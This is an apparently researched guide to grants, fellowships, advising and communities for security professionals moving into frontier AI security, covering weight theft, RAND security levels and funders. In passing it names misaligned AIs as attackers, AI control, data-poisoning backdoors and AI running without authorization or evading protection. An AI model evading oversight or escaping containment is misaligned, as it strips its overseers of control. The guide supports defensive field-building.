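# Fellowships, career grants and community events for security professionals entering AI security

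## What frontier AI security is and why funders pay people to enter it

Frontier AI security is the work of protecting the most capable AI models, and the computers that train and run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorized use. Much of it resembles ordinary information security. Engineers control who can log in to which systems, watch networks for intruders and attack their own defenses to find weaknesses. The setting is less ordinary because a handful of companies hold the assets, foreign intelligence services want them, and in some scenarios the AI model itself is the intruder.

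Since about 2019, funders and volunteers have set up grants, fellowships, courses and events to bring experienced security people into frontier AI security. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It says it funds this work because of global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of severe harm to people worldwide. Many of the funders and organizers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

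### What needs protecting, and from whom

The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove the restraints its developer trained into it. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes removing these restraints from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The 80,000 Hours career profile *AI security* describes both exotic theft, such as reading signals that leak from a chip, and mundane theft, such as an employee copying files to a personal account.

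Training data needs protection too, because an attacker who slips material into it can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave. Computing clusters need protection because a thief could use them to train or run a dangerous model. Companies also need to protect the techniques they use to build models. RAND covers these in a separate report and considers them much harder to contain than weights, because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

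A developer can copy a model without breaking in by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models. The companies used proxies and shared subscriptions, so defending against distillation is more like detecting customer fraud than securing servers.

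Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator*, a call for applicants to one of the funder's programs, lists the attackers as nation-states, terrorists, insiders and misaligned AIs, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions. The insider threat has already led to a criminal case. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in about October 2026 for planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

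Security people in this field grade defenses on RAND's five-level scale, and labels from it, such as "SL5", recur in job advertisements. As Ladish describes it, level 1 stops random attacks by individuals, and level 2 stops the opportunistic attacks every company faces, such as ransomware. Level 3 stops capable groups without state backing. Level 4 withstands moderately resourced state attacks, and level 5 is meant to withstand a top intelligence service that has made the company a priority.

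In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between security levels 2 and 3. On December 4, 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people. A guess and a leak are hard to compare, but they suggest that almost three years of hiring raised the companies' security by less than one level, while their models became far more worth stealing.

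### Where the jobs are

The most direct jobs are on the security teams of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These teams are young. Anthropic's had two part-time members in 2022, including Ladish, and by early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double in size.

Governments employ security professionals at technical institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy define problems and propose solutions. Startups and consultancies, including Irregular and Amodo Design, build technology or prototypes. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research work on AI control, which means getting useful work from a model its operators do not trust.

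Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who surveyed the field in the winter of 2025–26, describes how work passes between these employers. A think tank sets out an objective, a technical organization turns it into something usable, and companies adopt it through sales, standards or regulation. Chaver found the middle step weakest. Outside the AI companies, many proposals have no organization developing them.

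80,000 Hours reports that nonprofits and small firms can match other security salaries, governments pay less, and the leading AI companies pay a lot. According to Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm cited by Ma, most counterintelligence jobs at AI firms pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic hired nine people for such roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, while OpenAI went from nine in 2025 to 22. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

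Those numbers cover counterintelligence staff, so they are a poor guide to openings for a network engineer. For security work more broadly, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence, reports that nearly half of the AI-company positions on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. The board is selective, so the share across all jobs at these companies is probably lower.

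### The search that failed

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert. This person would judge which security measures were feasible and likely to deter attackers, help Open Philanthropy's grantees adopt them, and recruit more experts. By 2019 it had found nobody. Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, explained why in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

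Senior security professionals kept telling Open Philanthropy that this was a seller's market. A strong candidate could run a large team at a technology company for a six- or seven-figure salary. The role Open Philanthropy was offering matched no standard job title and would add little to a security résumé. Its staff knew too little about the field to judge candidates well, and they were wary because the person they chose would learn where their grantees were vulnerable. Grantees might also feel unable to refuse an adviser sent by their funder.

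Only the seller's market is evidence of a general shortage. The other reasons concern one unusual employer with a hard job to fill, and a single vacancy would be a weak reason to build a field. Zabel and Muehlhauser's larger argument was that states would try to steal from AI projects as those projects came closer to systems that could transform society. Theft would make it more likely that a malicious or careless actor deployed such a system first. It would also intensify races between developers, leaving less time for safety work.

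They put numbers on the demand, for security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk:

- about 3 to 15 people in 2019, mostly for AI-related roles;
- more than 25 within ten years, which they thought more likely than not;
- more than 75 within ten years, which they called "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply.

Their proposed remedy was for technical people who already worried about catastrophic risk to learn security at a company like Google or an agency like the NSA. They expected such people to mind the drawbacks of the jobs less, though whether shared motives matter in hiring is a separate question. They advised the switch only for someone comfortable with possibly not finding a relevant job within a couple of years. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the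 following week.

The advice has since reversed, and 80,000 Hours now holds that a security professional can learn the necessary AI background much more easily than an AI specialist can become good at security. That judgment is why so many current programs recruit people mid-career.

### Counting the field

Chaver's survey, published between November 2025 and mid-February 2026, contains the closest thing to a census. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on what the post calls AI infrastructure security, a shortlist of important problems that few people work on. That was equivalent to "probably something like 40-60" people working full-time. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the same area.

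The method was simple. Chaver listed organizations and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. The parts of the resulting table that appear to match the shortlist are these:

| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms to a high standard | 30–40 |
| Guarding training data and development against sabotage | 30–50 |
| Preventing misuse, including the use of stolen models | 2–10 |
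| Verifying what large computing clusters are running | 20–30 |
| Permissions and monitoring for AI that does a company's own work | 5–15 |
| Detecting and responding to AI running without authorization | 1–5 |

These ranges add up to 88–150, and the 120 is presumably their midpoint, 119, rounded up. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and warns that it probably missed independent and non-public research. The table does not record how much time anyone spends on the work, so the full-time figure is a guess based on an already uncertain headcount. The contrast with neighboring areas probably holds despite these uncertainties. Chaver put 150 to 200 people on securing critical infrastructure and 120 to 150 on securing code written by AI. For all of AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

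Chaver's 40 to 60 and the 2019 estimates measure different things, so Chaver's figure doesn't show that the forecast of more than 25 came true early. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand, the number of security experts whom employers focused on catastrophic risk would want. Chaver counted people already contributing, including think tank researchers, but not unfilled vacancies. Chaver also seems to have left out most of the AI companies' ordinary security staff. Anthropic's team alone numbered a few dozen in early 2024, about as many people as Chaver's table gives for protecting model weights everywhere. Demand exceeded 25 experts years ago if those staff are included; otherwise, whether it has done so depends on which jobs one regards as being about catastrophic risk.

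Chaver says the scarcest people are mid-career security engineers from AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security work. Engineers who know machine-learning systems in depth, especially their infrastructure and hardware, are next, along with people who can write standards and persuade companies or legislators to adopt them. Chaver would also like more founders. The 80,000 Hours profile lists much the same shortages: infrastructure security, hardware, verification, and people who combine long security experience with a real understanding of modern AI models.

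### Why a charity would pay for this

AI companies can afford to do their own recruiting, and 80,000 Hours tells experienced security professionals that they can start applying for jobs now, without further training. Charitable funding is therefore justified only if it supports work the companies won't do or reaches people they would otherwise miss.

There is a decent argument for the first. Ladish thinks commercial incentives might get a company to level 3, perhaps level 4, but very probably no further. RAND estimates that level 5 might take five years of research, and Ladish guesses that it would use about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals. Chaver adds that hardly anyone outside the AI safety community is likely to work on containing a misaligned AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that AI safety's technical research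 fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but finds very few programs that develop security talent.

None of this justifies paying for an engineer's career change if OpenAI would have hired them anyway. Chaver lists reasons the wider bet on security could fail. A superintelligent system may evade any protection, in which case the effort should go into making the system safe in the first place. Adequate security may cost too much, or fail because people can be persuaded to bypass it. Better security could also increase other risks by concentrating power or tempting a rival to strike first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* raises a newer doubt about how much human security work will remain as AI models get better at finding vulnerabilities.

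### The kinds of support, and what counts as a placement

Funders call this activity field-building, meaning work that increases the number and skill of people in a field. It takes five main forms:

- A career-transition grant gives an individual money for living costs or study while moving into a new line of work.
- A fellowship is a fixed period of supervised work on a project, usually with pay, outside a permanent job.
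- A bootcamp is an intensive course that lasts from one to several weeks.
- Events, from tracks at hacker conferences to invitation-only forums, let security people meet the field's researchers and employers.
- A professional group gives its members a standing place to trade advice and job leads; effective altruists interested in security careers had one on Facebook by December 2019.

The outcome to look for in all of them is a placement, meaning that a participant starts a job or funded full-time role whose main work is frontier AI security. Examples include an engineer joining Anthropic's security team and a founder winning funding to work full-time on verifying computing clusters. A bootcamp certificate, study grant or fellowship place does not count, though each may lead to a placement later. The reader who left for Google's rotation in 2019 would not count either, unless that job or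 a later one turned to protecting frontier models. It is harder to determine whether a placement would have happened without the program.

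## Advice and professional communities around effective altruism

Security professionals who want to work on frontier AI have to choose early on whether to apply for jobs right away or do a program first. Much of the free advice on that choice comes from organizations and volunteers around effective altruism. Some still answer emails and make introductions, while others have become inactive.

### Apply now, or use a program first

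80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, tells people with a lot of security experience to start applying for AI security jobs, because AI is easier to learn than security. The AI knowledge most of these jobs need is conceptual, and an engineer can pick it up alone or at work. Security skill, including the habit of asking how someone would break a system, takes years to develop. Most leaders in AI safety already know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, so they need people who have it.

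80,000 Hours' advice became narrower during 2026. In June, it told people with the right skills that they could apply "without further training or a long transition period". By October, it had dropped the words about training. It also now recommended the career to people who have security experience or can get it quickly, rather than to anybody well suited to it. Dropping the words may have been ordinary editing, but the change in recommendation looks deliberate.

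Applying for a job before joining a program also takes little time, a few evenings compared with weeks or months for a program. A rejection may show what the applicant lacks, and they can then pick a program that provides it. This works less well for someone who cannot yet name a job they want. For people who want to explore first, the June edition suggests a conference, a research fellowship, a week-long bootcamp, an introductory AI course, a career-transition grant or an advising call. 80,000 Hours treats all of these as optional.

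The 80,000 Hours profile gives no figures for how many experienced applicants get hired or how long they wait, so its remark that they might be hired sooner than they expect is an impression. Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* also advises experienced people to apply directly, but the two sources are not independent, and their agreement is closer to one opinion than two. The profile's acknowledgments thank Chaver, whose job at Coefficient Giving is to bring people into the field. *Abbey Chaver*, a Coefficient Giving staff page, lists the post as Associate Program Officer for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, held since September 2025. The profile also refers readers to Coefficient Giving for funding. None of this shows that Chaver shaped the profile's advice.

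"Experienced" is a vague word, too. Someone who has managed compliance at a retail bank for fifteen years has plenty of experience, but not the engineering background that Chaver finds scarcest, and neither Chaver nor 80,000 Hours offers much reason to expect a quick offer. Several other things improve the odds, according to 80,000 Hours:

- the right to work in the United States or, second best, the United Kingdom;
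- eligibility for a security clearance;
- management experience, since the field has far more junior people than senior ones;
- research experience, which helps where nobody has settled on a method yet.

80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. It also suggests a technical AI fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR, or a job with a leading academic or research group. It urges speed because it thinks the problems are urgent.

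Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the organization's earlier career review of information security in 2023, recommended a slower start, with the first few years spent in a broad defensive job, such as security analyst or security engineer, at an employer that already does security well. Small nonprofits often have nobody to train a junior. In a reply to a reader of *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) similarly guessed that the best preparation would expose someone to many kinds of problems and to very capable attackers.

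Much of this disagreement is about timing. A broad apprenticeship leads to AI security work only if AI companies still need human security engineers three or four years from now. A narrow specialty may get someone into the field sooner, but it can become less important, and 80,000 Hours warns that work in this field may not stay useful for long. The broad route looks safer for someone who doesn't have a security job yet, because a defensive job at a bank or technology company is worth having even if they never move into AI security.

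### The groups and the advisers

In 2022 Ladish was working part-time on Anthropic's security and, as a side project, trying to recruit more people to the field with Bloomfield's help. "It was a very nervous place to be emotionally," Ladish recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By February 2024 an event at the hacker conference DEF CON had drawn about 100 people, and many more were approaching Ladish and 80,000 Hours about the work.

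Jason Clinton, who came from Google to lead Anthropic's security team, ran a reading group to train security engineers. This was presumably the book club that Clinton announced in March 2023, which appears in *Information security*, a dated list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reading took five months and was the first part of an 18-month program that Clinton had used to turn software engineers into security staff. Clinton made clear that the book alone would not be enough for a career change.

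Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. A newcomer in late 2026 can look to these places for help:

| Channel | What it offers | How to join | Latest sign of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours advising | Free one-to-one advice; introductions to employers, funders and mentors | Apply on its website | On offer in October 2026 |
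| Heron advising | Career advice specifically for information security | Book a call | Recommended by 80,000 Hours in June 2026 |
| Conference mentoring by Bloomfield | Advice on security and IT careers | Meet at a conference, or send a message on the Forum | Offered in May 2024 |
| Information Security in Effective Altruism | Online professional group | Through its page on the Forum | No upcoming events in December 2025 |
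| Facebook group | Discussion of security careers | Follow the link in Zabel and Muehlhauser's post | Announced in December 2019; absent from 80,000 Hours' 2026 list of first steps |
| Forum posts on information security | News, vacancies, calls for applicants | Open to any reader | New posts in November 2026 |

The EA Forum page *Information Security in Effective Altruism* describes the professional group as being for members of the effective altruism community who want to apply security to catastrophic risk or the movement's other causes. That wording may put off security engineers who have never heard of the movement.

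Public discussion has declined. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post drew 35 comments in 2019 and after, and Clinton's book club drew 16. The EA Forum list has just under 40 posts from 2026, up to late November, and none has more than six comments. The age of the older posts explains little of the gap, because most replies to a forum post arrive in its first weeks.

Discussion has probably moved off the Forum. 80,000 Hours describes Slack channels that several organizations share, and frequent events and meetups in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who lives far from both places and follows only the Forum will mostly find notices, such as a call for applicants to a bootcamp in Singapore, vacancies at Apollo Research and a digest of AI and cybersecurity news.

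Individual advice is the part most worth using, and it takes little more than time. 80,000 Hours covers many careers and knows many employers. Heron specializes in security, so it suits someone with a technical question about where a particular skill fits. It also runs a research fellowship, which the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes as open to people with no AI experience. Heron launched with support from Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours recommends Heron, so the two may not give independent advice. A useful question for any adviser is which employers have hired someone with a similar background, and when.

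### Whether motive matters

A group for security professionals who worry about catastrophic risk makes most sense if that worry is useful at work. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it was, because they expected people who already cared about these risks to accept unusual roles with little prestige and to focus more on resisting attacks by states. Bloomfield went further in a 2023 review, writing that readers could have "an outsized impact relative to another potential hire" at an organization whose cause they understood. Bloomfield argued that standard security advice serves profit and regulation, so someone has to adapt it to an organization with other aims.

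One reader of the review found this surprising. Couldn't an organization just hire an ordinary professional and explain what it was worried about?

A reply described two cases where explaining had failed. In the first, a company with altruistic goals clearly explained its motives to contractors, but they still wrote the kind of policies that reassure customers, including a warning to staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second, the successful security chief of a large technology company heard about the damage that leaks from AI startups could do to the world and recommended that the startups buy cyber insurance, though a payout would help only the startup. The reply attributed this recommendation to the security chief being unused to thinking about harm beyond the company, not to callousness.

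The reader then wondered whether a consultancy could solve the problem. A few people who understood both security and the cause could brief contractors for many organizations, and hardly anyone else would need to understand both. That seems right for well-defined technical jobs such as installing a security product, but it works less well where someone must decide every week which risks to accept, because a visiting consultant does not have to deal with the consequences.

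Open Philanthropy's failed search fits both accounts. Zabel and Muehlhauser said that a few consultants had not met its needs, and that experienced security people had not readily adapted their thinking to unusual threats. A reader of their post had hired security consultants a couple of times, at perhaps $200 an hour or more, and found it no harder than hiring usually is, but that reader had in mind work like encrypting cloud servers. Few people, whatever their motives, could do the job Open Philanthropy wanted done, which was to think through attacks by states on several organizations, design partly custom defenses, weigh them against convenience and train the staff.

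The AI companies provide better evidence because they have hired many more people. Their recent recruits include counterintelligence specialists and people from the CIA, who would plan for state attackers without any influence from effective altruism.

Clinton's background complicates both sides' arguments because it combines long experience at Google with enough interest in effective altruism to run a book club on its forum. Perhaps a team needs only its leader to take catastrophic risk seriously and can hire everyone else for their skill, but this is a guess from one example.

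On this evidence, motive matters for a minority of jobs. The only security officer at a small nonprofit has to set priorities without much guidance, so it helps to understand the organization's purpose. Chaver wants think tank researchers to know about catastrophic risk as well as security and policy. For an engineering job at an AI company, motive seems helpful but not essential. 80,000 Hours lists a focus on catastrophic risk among "a few other things that help", alongside work rights and clearances. Nobody seems to have compared how well motivated hires and other hires perform, or how long they stay. That comparison would do more to settle the dispute than these anecdotes.

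### The case for staying in infrastructure

Bloomfield has mentored people at effective altruism conferences for several years. At first, people in security and IT asked whether they should retrain as machine-learning researchers, and Bloomfield often told them to stay where they were, which relieved many of them. By 2024, after the movement had become interested in security, people in other technical jobs were asking how to retrain as security specialists, which Bloomfield thought was often a mistake too.

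The argument is that people who build and run an organization's cloud systems, accounts and laptops well remove weaknesses that a security specialist would otherwise only report. Bloomfield admits that experienced technologists can build more robust systems than Bloomfield can. An organization with an IT team and one security specialist is therefore likely to be safer than one with a whole security team and no other technologists. Organizations working on AI risk also need infrastructure people for their main work, such as running the cloud systems where they test models.

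Bloomfield still calls security a great choice for someone who has yet to settle on a career, but objects to everybody converging on it. Technologists also move between specialties fairly easily, so a person who stays in infrastructure now can switch to security later. Bloomfield's 2023 review notes that many people in security started in other IT roles.

Chaver's list of shortages supports part of this. It includes engineers who already know machine-learning infrastructure, and they could damage their prospects by starting again as junior security analysts. The support is weaker for general IT work. Running the laptops and accounts of an AI safety nonprofit may be valuable, but it would seldom count as a placement in frontier AI security. Bloomfield's claim about the mix of staff is plausible, but it also rests on professional judgment and would be hard to test.

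### Why many security professionals stay away

Most security professionals never encounter these groups. They read security blogs, go to local hacker conferences and worry about ransomware, audits and outages because that is their job. Many also discount new claims about AI because vendors have promised for years that it would transform security. Even people who become interested in AI security may find only jobs securing a company's chatbot.

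Some security professionals know about effective altruism and disagree with it. A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, who had studied with people in security and tried to hire a security officer, wrote that many people in the field thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risk, for various reasons. Many of the same people feared that mass surveillance could produce a totalitarian state that nobody could remove, so they were willing to consider very large, lasting harms but doubted the ones effective altruists focus on.

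Small obstacles have also put people off. In 2019, 80,000 Hours used a Google form to find security experts, and only people with a Google account could see it. A commenter complained that this would deter many security-minded people, since caring about privacy is part of their work, and copied out the questions for anyone who refused to log in. 80,000 Hours has since closed the form. The professional group from the same year was on Facebook.

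80,000 Hours also concedes a professional grievance, that early research on AI control missed useful ideas from sandboxing, the established practice of running untrusted software in isolation. A security engineer who watches newcomers rediscover a familiar technique under a new name may reasonably wonder what else they have missed. 80,000 Hours presents this as a reason to join, since such an engineer could save colleagues from repeating old work. That is true, but the engineer would have to put up with colleagues who may not be able to judge the engineer's work.

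Organizers have mostly responded by asking security professionals to agree with less. 80,000 Hours tells them that the methods will be familiar, that they can learn about AI on the job, and that they can ignore the surrounding community. Chaver's short pitch is that if AI becomes very powerful, people should be careful about who has access to it and whether it can take unauthorized actions. Any security engineer will recognize this as access control, and agreeing with it requires no view about superintelligence. Chaver also says Coefficient Giving is interested in funding courses that teach security engineers about AI risk, and places for them to meet. Some trainers sell their courses to employers as compliance and risk management training, and include loss of control over AI in the syllabus.

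These answers address ignorance and unfamiliar vocabulary better than they address disagreement. An engineer who has considered the argument about catastrophic risk and rejected it is unlikely to change their mind because the compliance budget paid for the course. That engineer may still take a job protecting model weights, for the salary or the technical problem, and would do as much good there as a believer with the same skills. The number of security professionals in each group is unknown, since the only evidence is a handful of comments and recruiters' impressions.

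### Three people deciding

A senior cloud security engineer should apply for jobs this week, since both Chaver and 80,000 Hours list this background as in short supply. The AI companies are the obvious place to start, followed by Irregular, RAND and the government institutes in Washington and London. A call with Heron or 80,000 Hours is worth booking that week for the introductions, and a few evenings spent learning how companies train and deploy models will help in interviews. A fellowship or grant makes sense only if the engineer wants to do something a current employer would not allow, such as research or founding an organization, or if several rejections suggest a gap in AI knowledge.

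The choice is harder for a penetration tester with four years' experience, who breaks into clients' systems with permission and reports the weaknesses. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much counts as "a lot of experience". It lists penetration testing as a valuable skill, while Chaver considers the testing of AI models relatively well supplied with people and money. The tester can act on both views by focusing on infrastructure. Chaver notes that organizations developing new defenses need people who can attack those defenses as a state would.

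A likely weakness, according to Bloomfield, is that testers at service companies see less of how an organization runs its defenses and seldom choose their clients. So the tester should apply for a handful of jobs that involve attacking clusters, or the controls around untrusted AI, and use an advising call to ask whether the lack of defensive work is a problem. If it is, a year or two on a cloud security team will probably help more than another course. If the tester instead lacks knowledge of AI, a bootcamp is a quicker way to gain it.

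A software engineer with no security background should first check whether a change is necessary. Someone who has built training clusters or other machine-learning infrastructure can apply for jobs as they are. Someone who writes ordinary business software and wants to move into security can start with free online exercises, then ask their employer for a transfer or rotation to its security team. This lets them keep their salary while they find out whether the work suits them. Clinton's 18 months is a realistic guide to how long the move takes. An engineer who would prefer research and can bear the risk could instead apply for a technical AI fellowship. Zabel and Muehlhauser's old warning about a possible wait of a couple of years applies to this person more than to the others.

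## Applying for a career-transition grant

A career-transition grant is most useful to an engineer whom AI companies have rejected for knowing too little about machine-learning systems, and whose demanding job leaves too little time to learn. As of December 2026, the two obvious places to apply are Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals for years, announced in August that it was closing.

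### Coefficient Giving's program

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, online courses, professional certifications and time spent exploring a new career. One sample applicant is a software engineer who wants to spend three months studying for information security certifications and hopes eventually to work for an organization that reduces catastrophic risk. Another is a management consultant who would spend three months exploring options and applying for jobs.

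Applicants fill in a form and supply:

- a proposal of up to 250 words;
- a personal statement of up to 250 words;
- an approximate budget of up to half a page;
- a CV of up to two pages;
- academic transcripts, if they have them;
- answers to a few other questions.

The funder accepts applications all year, with no deadline or quota. It aims to review each one within six weeks but doesn't guarantee this, and applicants can request a faster decision on the form. It may ask for more information or hold a short video interview. It may also share the application with outside advisers, and applying counts as consent to this. Security professionals should therefore leave out anything confidential about their current employer's defenses.

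Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about catastrophic risk or the long-term future. It accepts that a plan may fail, but wants evidence that the applicant has thought critically about where the new career leads and how it would reduce the risk. Motive therefore matters more for the grant than for most of the jobs it might lead to, and an application based only on interest in the technical work would be weak.

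Grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant period, including fellowships, other grants and paid work such as a two-week penetration test. Coefficient Giving may then change the size or length of the grant. The program does not seem to require full-time study, since one past recipient used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships.

### Whether the money makes a difference

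Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot otherwise find enough money, or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions. It may reject promising applicants who have equivalent support. It seems to have had students in mind, because its example of restricted funding is a scholarship that limits a student's research or requires teaching. The rule is harder to apply to an engineer who earns $200,000 a year.

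It is unclear from the published criteria whether savings count as other support, but a reviewer could reasonably treat them that way. Someone with $150,000 in the bank can pay for four months of study, so a grant might only protect their savings. A reviewer might also doubt that an applicant with a good résumé needs a grant, since 80,000 Hours believes experienced people can apply for AI security jobs without retraining.

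Applicants do best to explain honestly what would happen without the grant. For example, an engineer might need their savings to support a family, or might have to study at weekends and take a year over it. A delay may be enough to justify funding. Coefficient Giving profiles one past recipient who estimated that the move would have come several months later without the grant. An engineer who would resign and study anyway has a weak case.

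The test depends heavily on what applicants say about themselves. A reviewer can't observe what an applicant would have done without the grant, and one who admits to having other options may do worse than one who doesn't mention them. It is still a reasonable question for a charity to ask.

### BlueDot's grants

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks" but make the final decisions itself. The notice was still up on July 2. Those weeks are long over, and BlueDot takes applications for its own grants, so it makes sense in December to treat the two as separate programs. Applicants who want to know who will read their application can email Coefficient Giving.

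BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000. By mid-November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 of them for a total of $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* records a somewhat larger total of $6.7 million for individuals from 2022 to 2024. Both totals also cover fields other than security, including biosecurity in BlueDot's case.

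The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. It interviews selected applicants and may contact a reference. Grantees also get advice and, where possible, introductions. They work full-time on the transition without another job, send weekly progress updates and write a short report at the end. Anyone who finds a full-time job early returns the rest of the grant.

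BlueDot looks for recent, concrete action, such as research, technical work or writing, and work samples from another field can count. It asks what the grant would change, such as the timing, focus or ambition of the move, but says the move need not be impossible without the grant. This makes BlueDot the easier funder for a well-paid engineer to persuade, but it probably also means that BlueDot more often funds moves that would have happened anyway.

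In April 2026, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* were for people already in its network, mainly those who had taken or taught its courses. By November, applicants no longer needed any connection to BlueDot. The April guidance is still useful for deciding what to propose. In it, BlueDot asked for a period of talking to people, testing ideas and trying short projects, rather than "six months alone with a laptop".

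BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or PhD, but Coefficient Giving will. BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia.

Someone who only needs a course fee or a plane ticket can apply for a smaller grant. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* pay up to $20,000 for time, living costs, research or conference travel. The application takes 15 minutes, and the wait is about five days. The average across 1,362 grants is about $3,200. Early grants were smaller. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650, most of them for computing costs. BlueDot says people in its own network or active in the AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to get a grant, which puts security professionals without those connections at a disadvantage.

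### After the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million. The average was about $42,000, including grants to organizations. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead explains the decision to close it. The managers wanted to do other work, and other funders had started making many career-transition grants. Grants to individuals were also among those that took a disproportionate amount of legal effort.

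About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applications and other projects. The rest, about $900,000, went toward starting a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. LTFF applicants who had agreed to share their applications did not need to reapply.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications from individuals at any time. It supports "training for researchers or practitioners", which could include a security engineer. But its managers think the field already has plenty of programs to develop people and too few new organizations, so an engineer who wants to start a project has a better chance than one who wants to study. In August EA Funds declined to promise a response time and warned that the first few months would be slow. It said it would publish figures in a later quarterly report.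 The first report is due before the end of 2026.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, grew out of the LTFF in December 2023 and shared most of its staff. ARM Fund's *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* lists the fund's areas as technical alignment research, policy, and training for new researchers. Security careers aren't on the list. The closest public example is a $15,000 grant for exploratory research on machine learning, China's attitude toward AI, and cybersecurity, which the ARM Fund team recommended while at the LTFF. Because that grant paid for research, it is weak evidence that the fund would support a career change.

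The team's other past grants vary widely, so they give little idea of a normal stipend. ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists $12,321 for a four-month research visit and $220,000 for a year of independent research, which is about six times as much per month.

Some of the ARM Fund's money now goes through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank applications and funders choose whose rankings to follow. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, launched it in mid-2026. Habryka (2026) wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that the ARM Fund and the LTFF were each putting about $2 million into a first round of $15 million to $25 million. Individuals anywhere can apply, though the platform probably can't pay people in India or Russia.

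The drawback is the wait, because rounds come every three months and applications close two months before the results. The next results are due around January 22, 2027, so anyone applying in December has probably missed that round and would hear in April, then wait up to a month for the money. Some funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. Habryka hopes these will eventually reach most successful applicants within two weeks, but applicants can't count on that yet.

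| Source | Size of grant | Time to an answer | Fit for a security engineer changing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No published range | Aims for six weeks | Good; security study is one of its examples |
| BlueDot transition grant | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | Good for full-time transitions |
| BlueDot Rapid Grant | Up to $20,000 | About five days | Good for a course or trip |
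| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | No published target | Possible, but better for new projects |
| Lightcone Commons, with ARM Fund money | Depends on the funders | Probably April 2027 | Poor for urgent living costs |

### Money for projects

Searches for AI security grants also turn up programs that pay for research or tools. The best known is OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, which began in 2023. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports that it had received over 600 applications. Recipients included a Berkeley laboratory working on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Mithril Security, another recipient, built a prototype for running models so that even administrators cannot see users' data.

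One recipient was an individual, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, but even that grant supported something other people could use, a workshop and a starter kit for investigators, journalists and security professionals. An engineer who needs four months' rent while learning about training clusters isn't offering OpenAI anything comparable. OpenAI was inviting proposals in June 2024, but anyone interested would need to check whether it still is.

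Other project funding may help even less with living costs. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, which can't be used for living expenses. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is reserving its remaining money for narrowly defined research projects.

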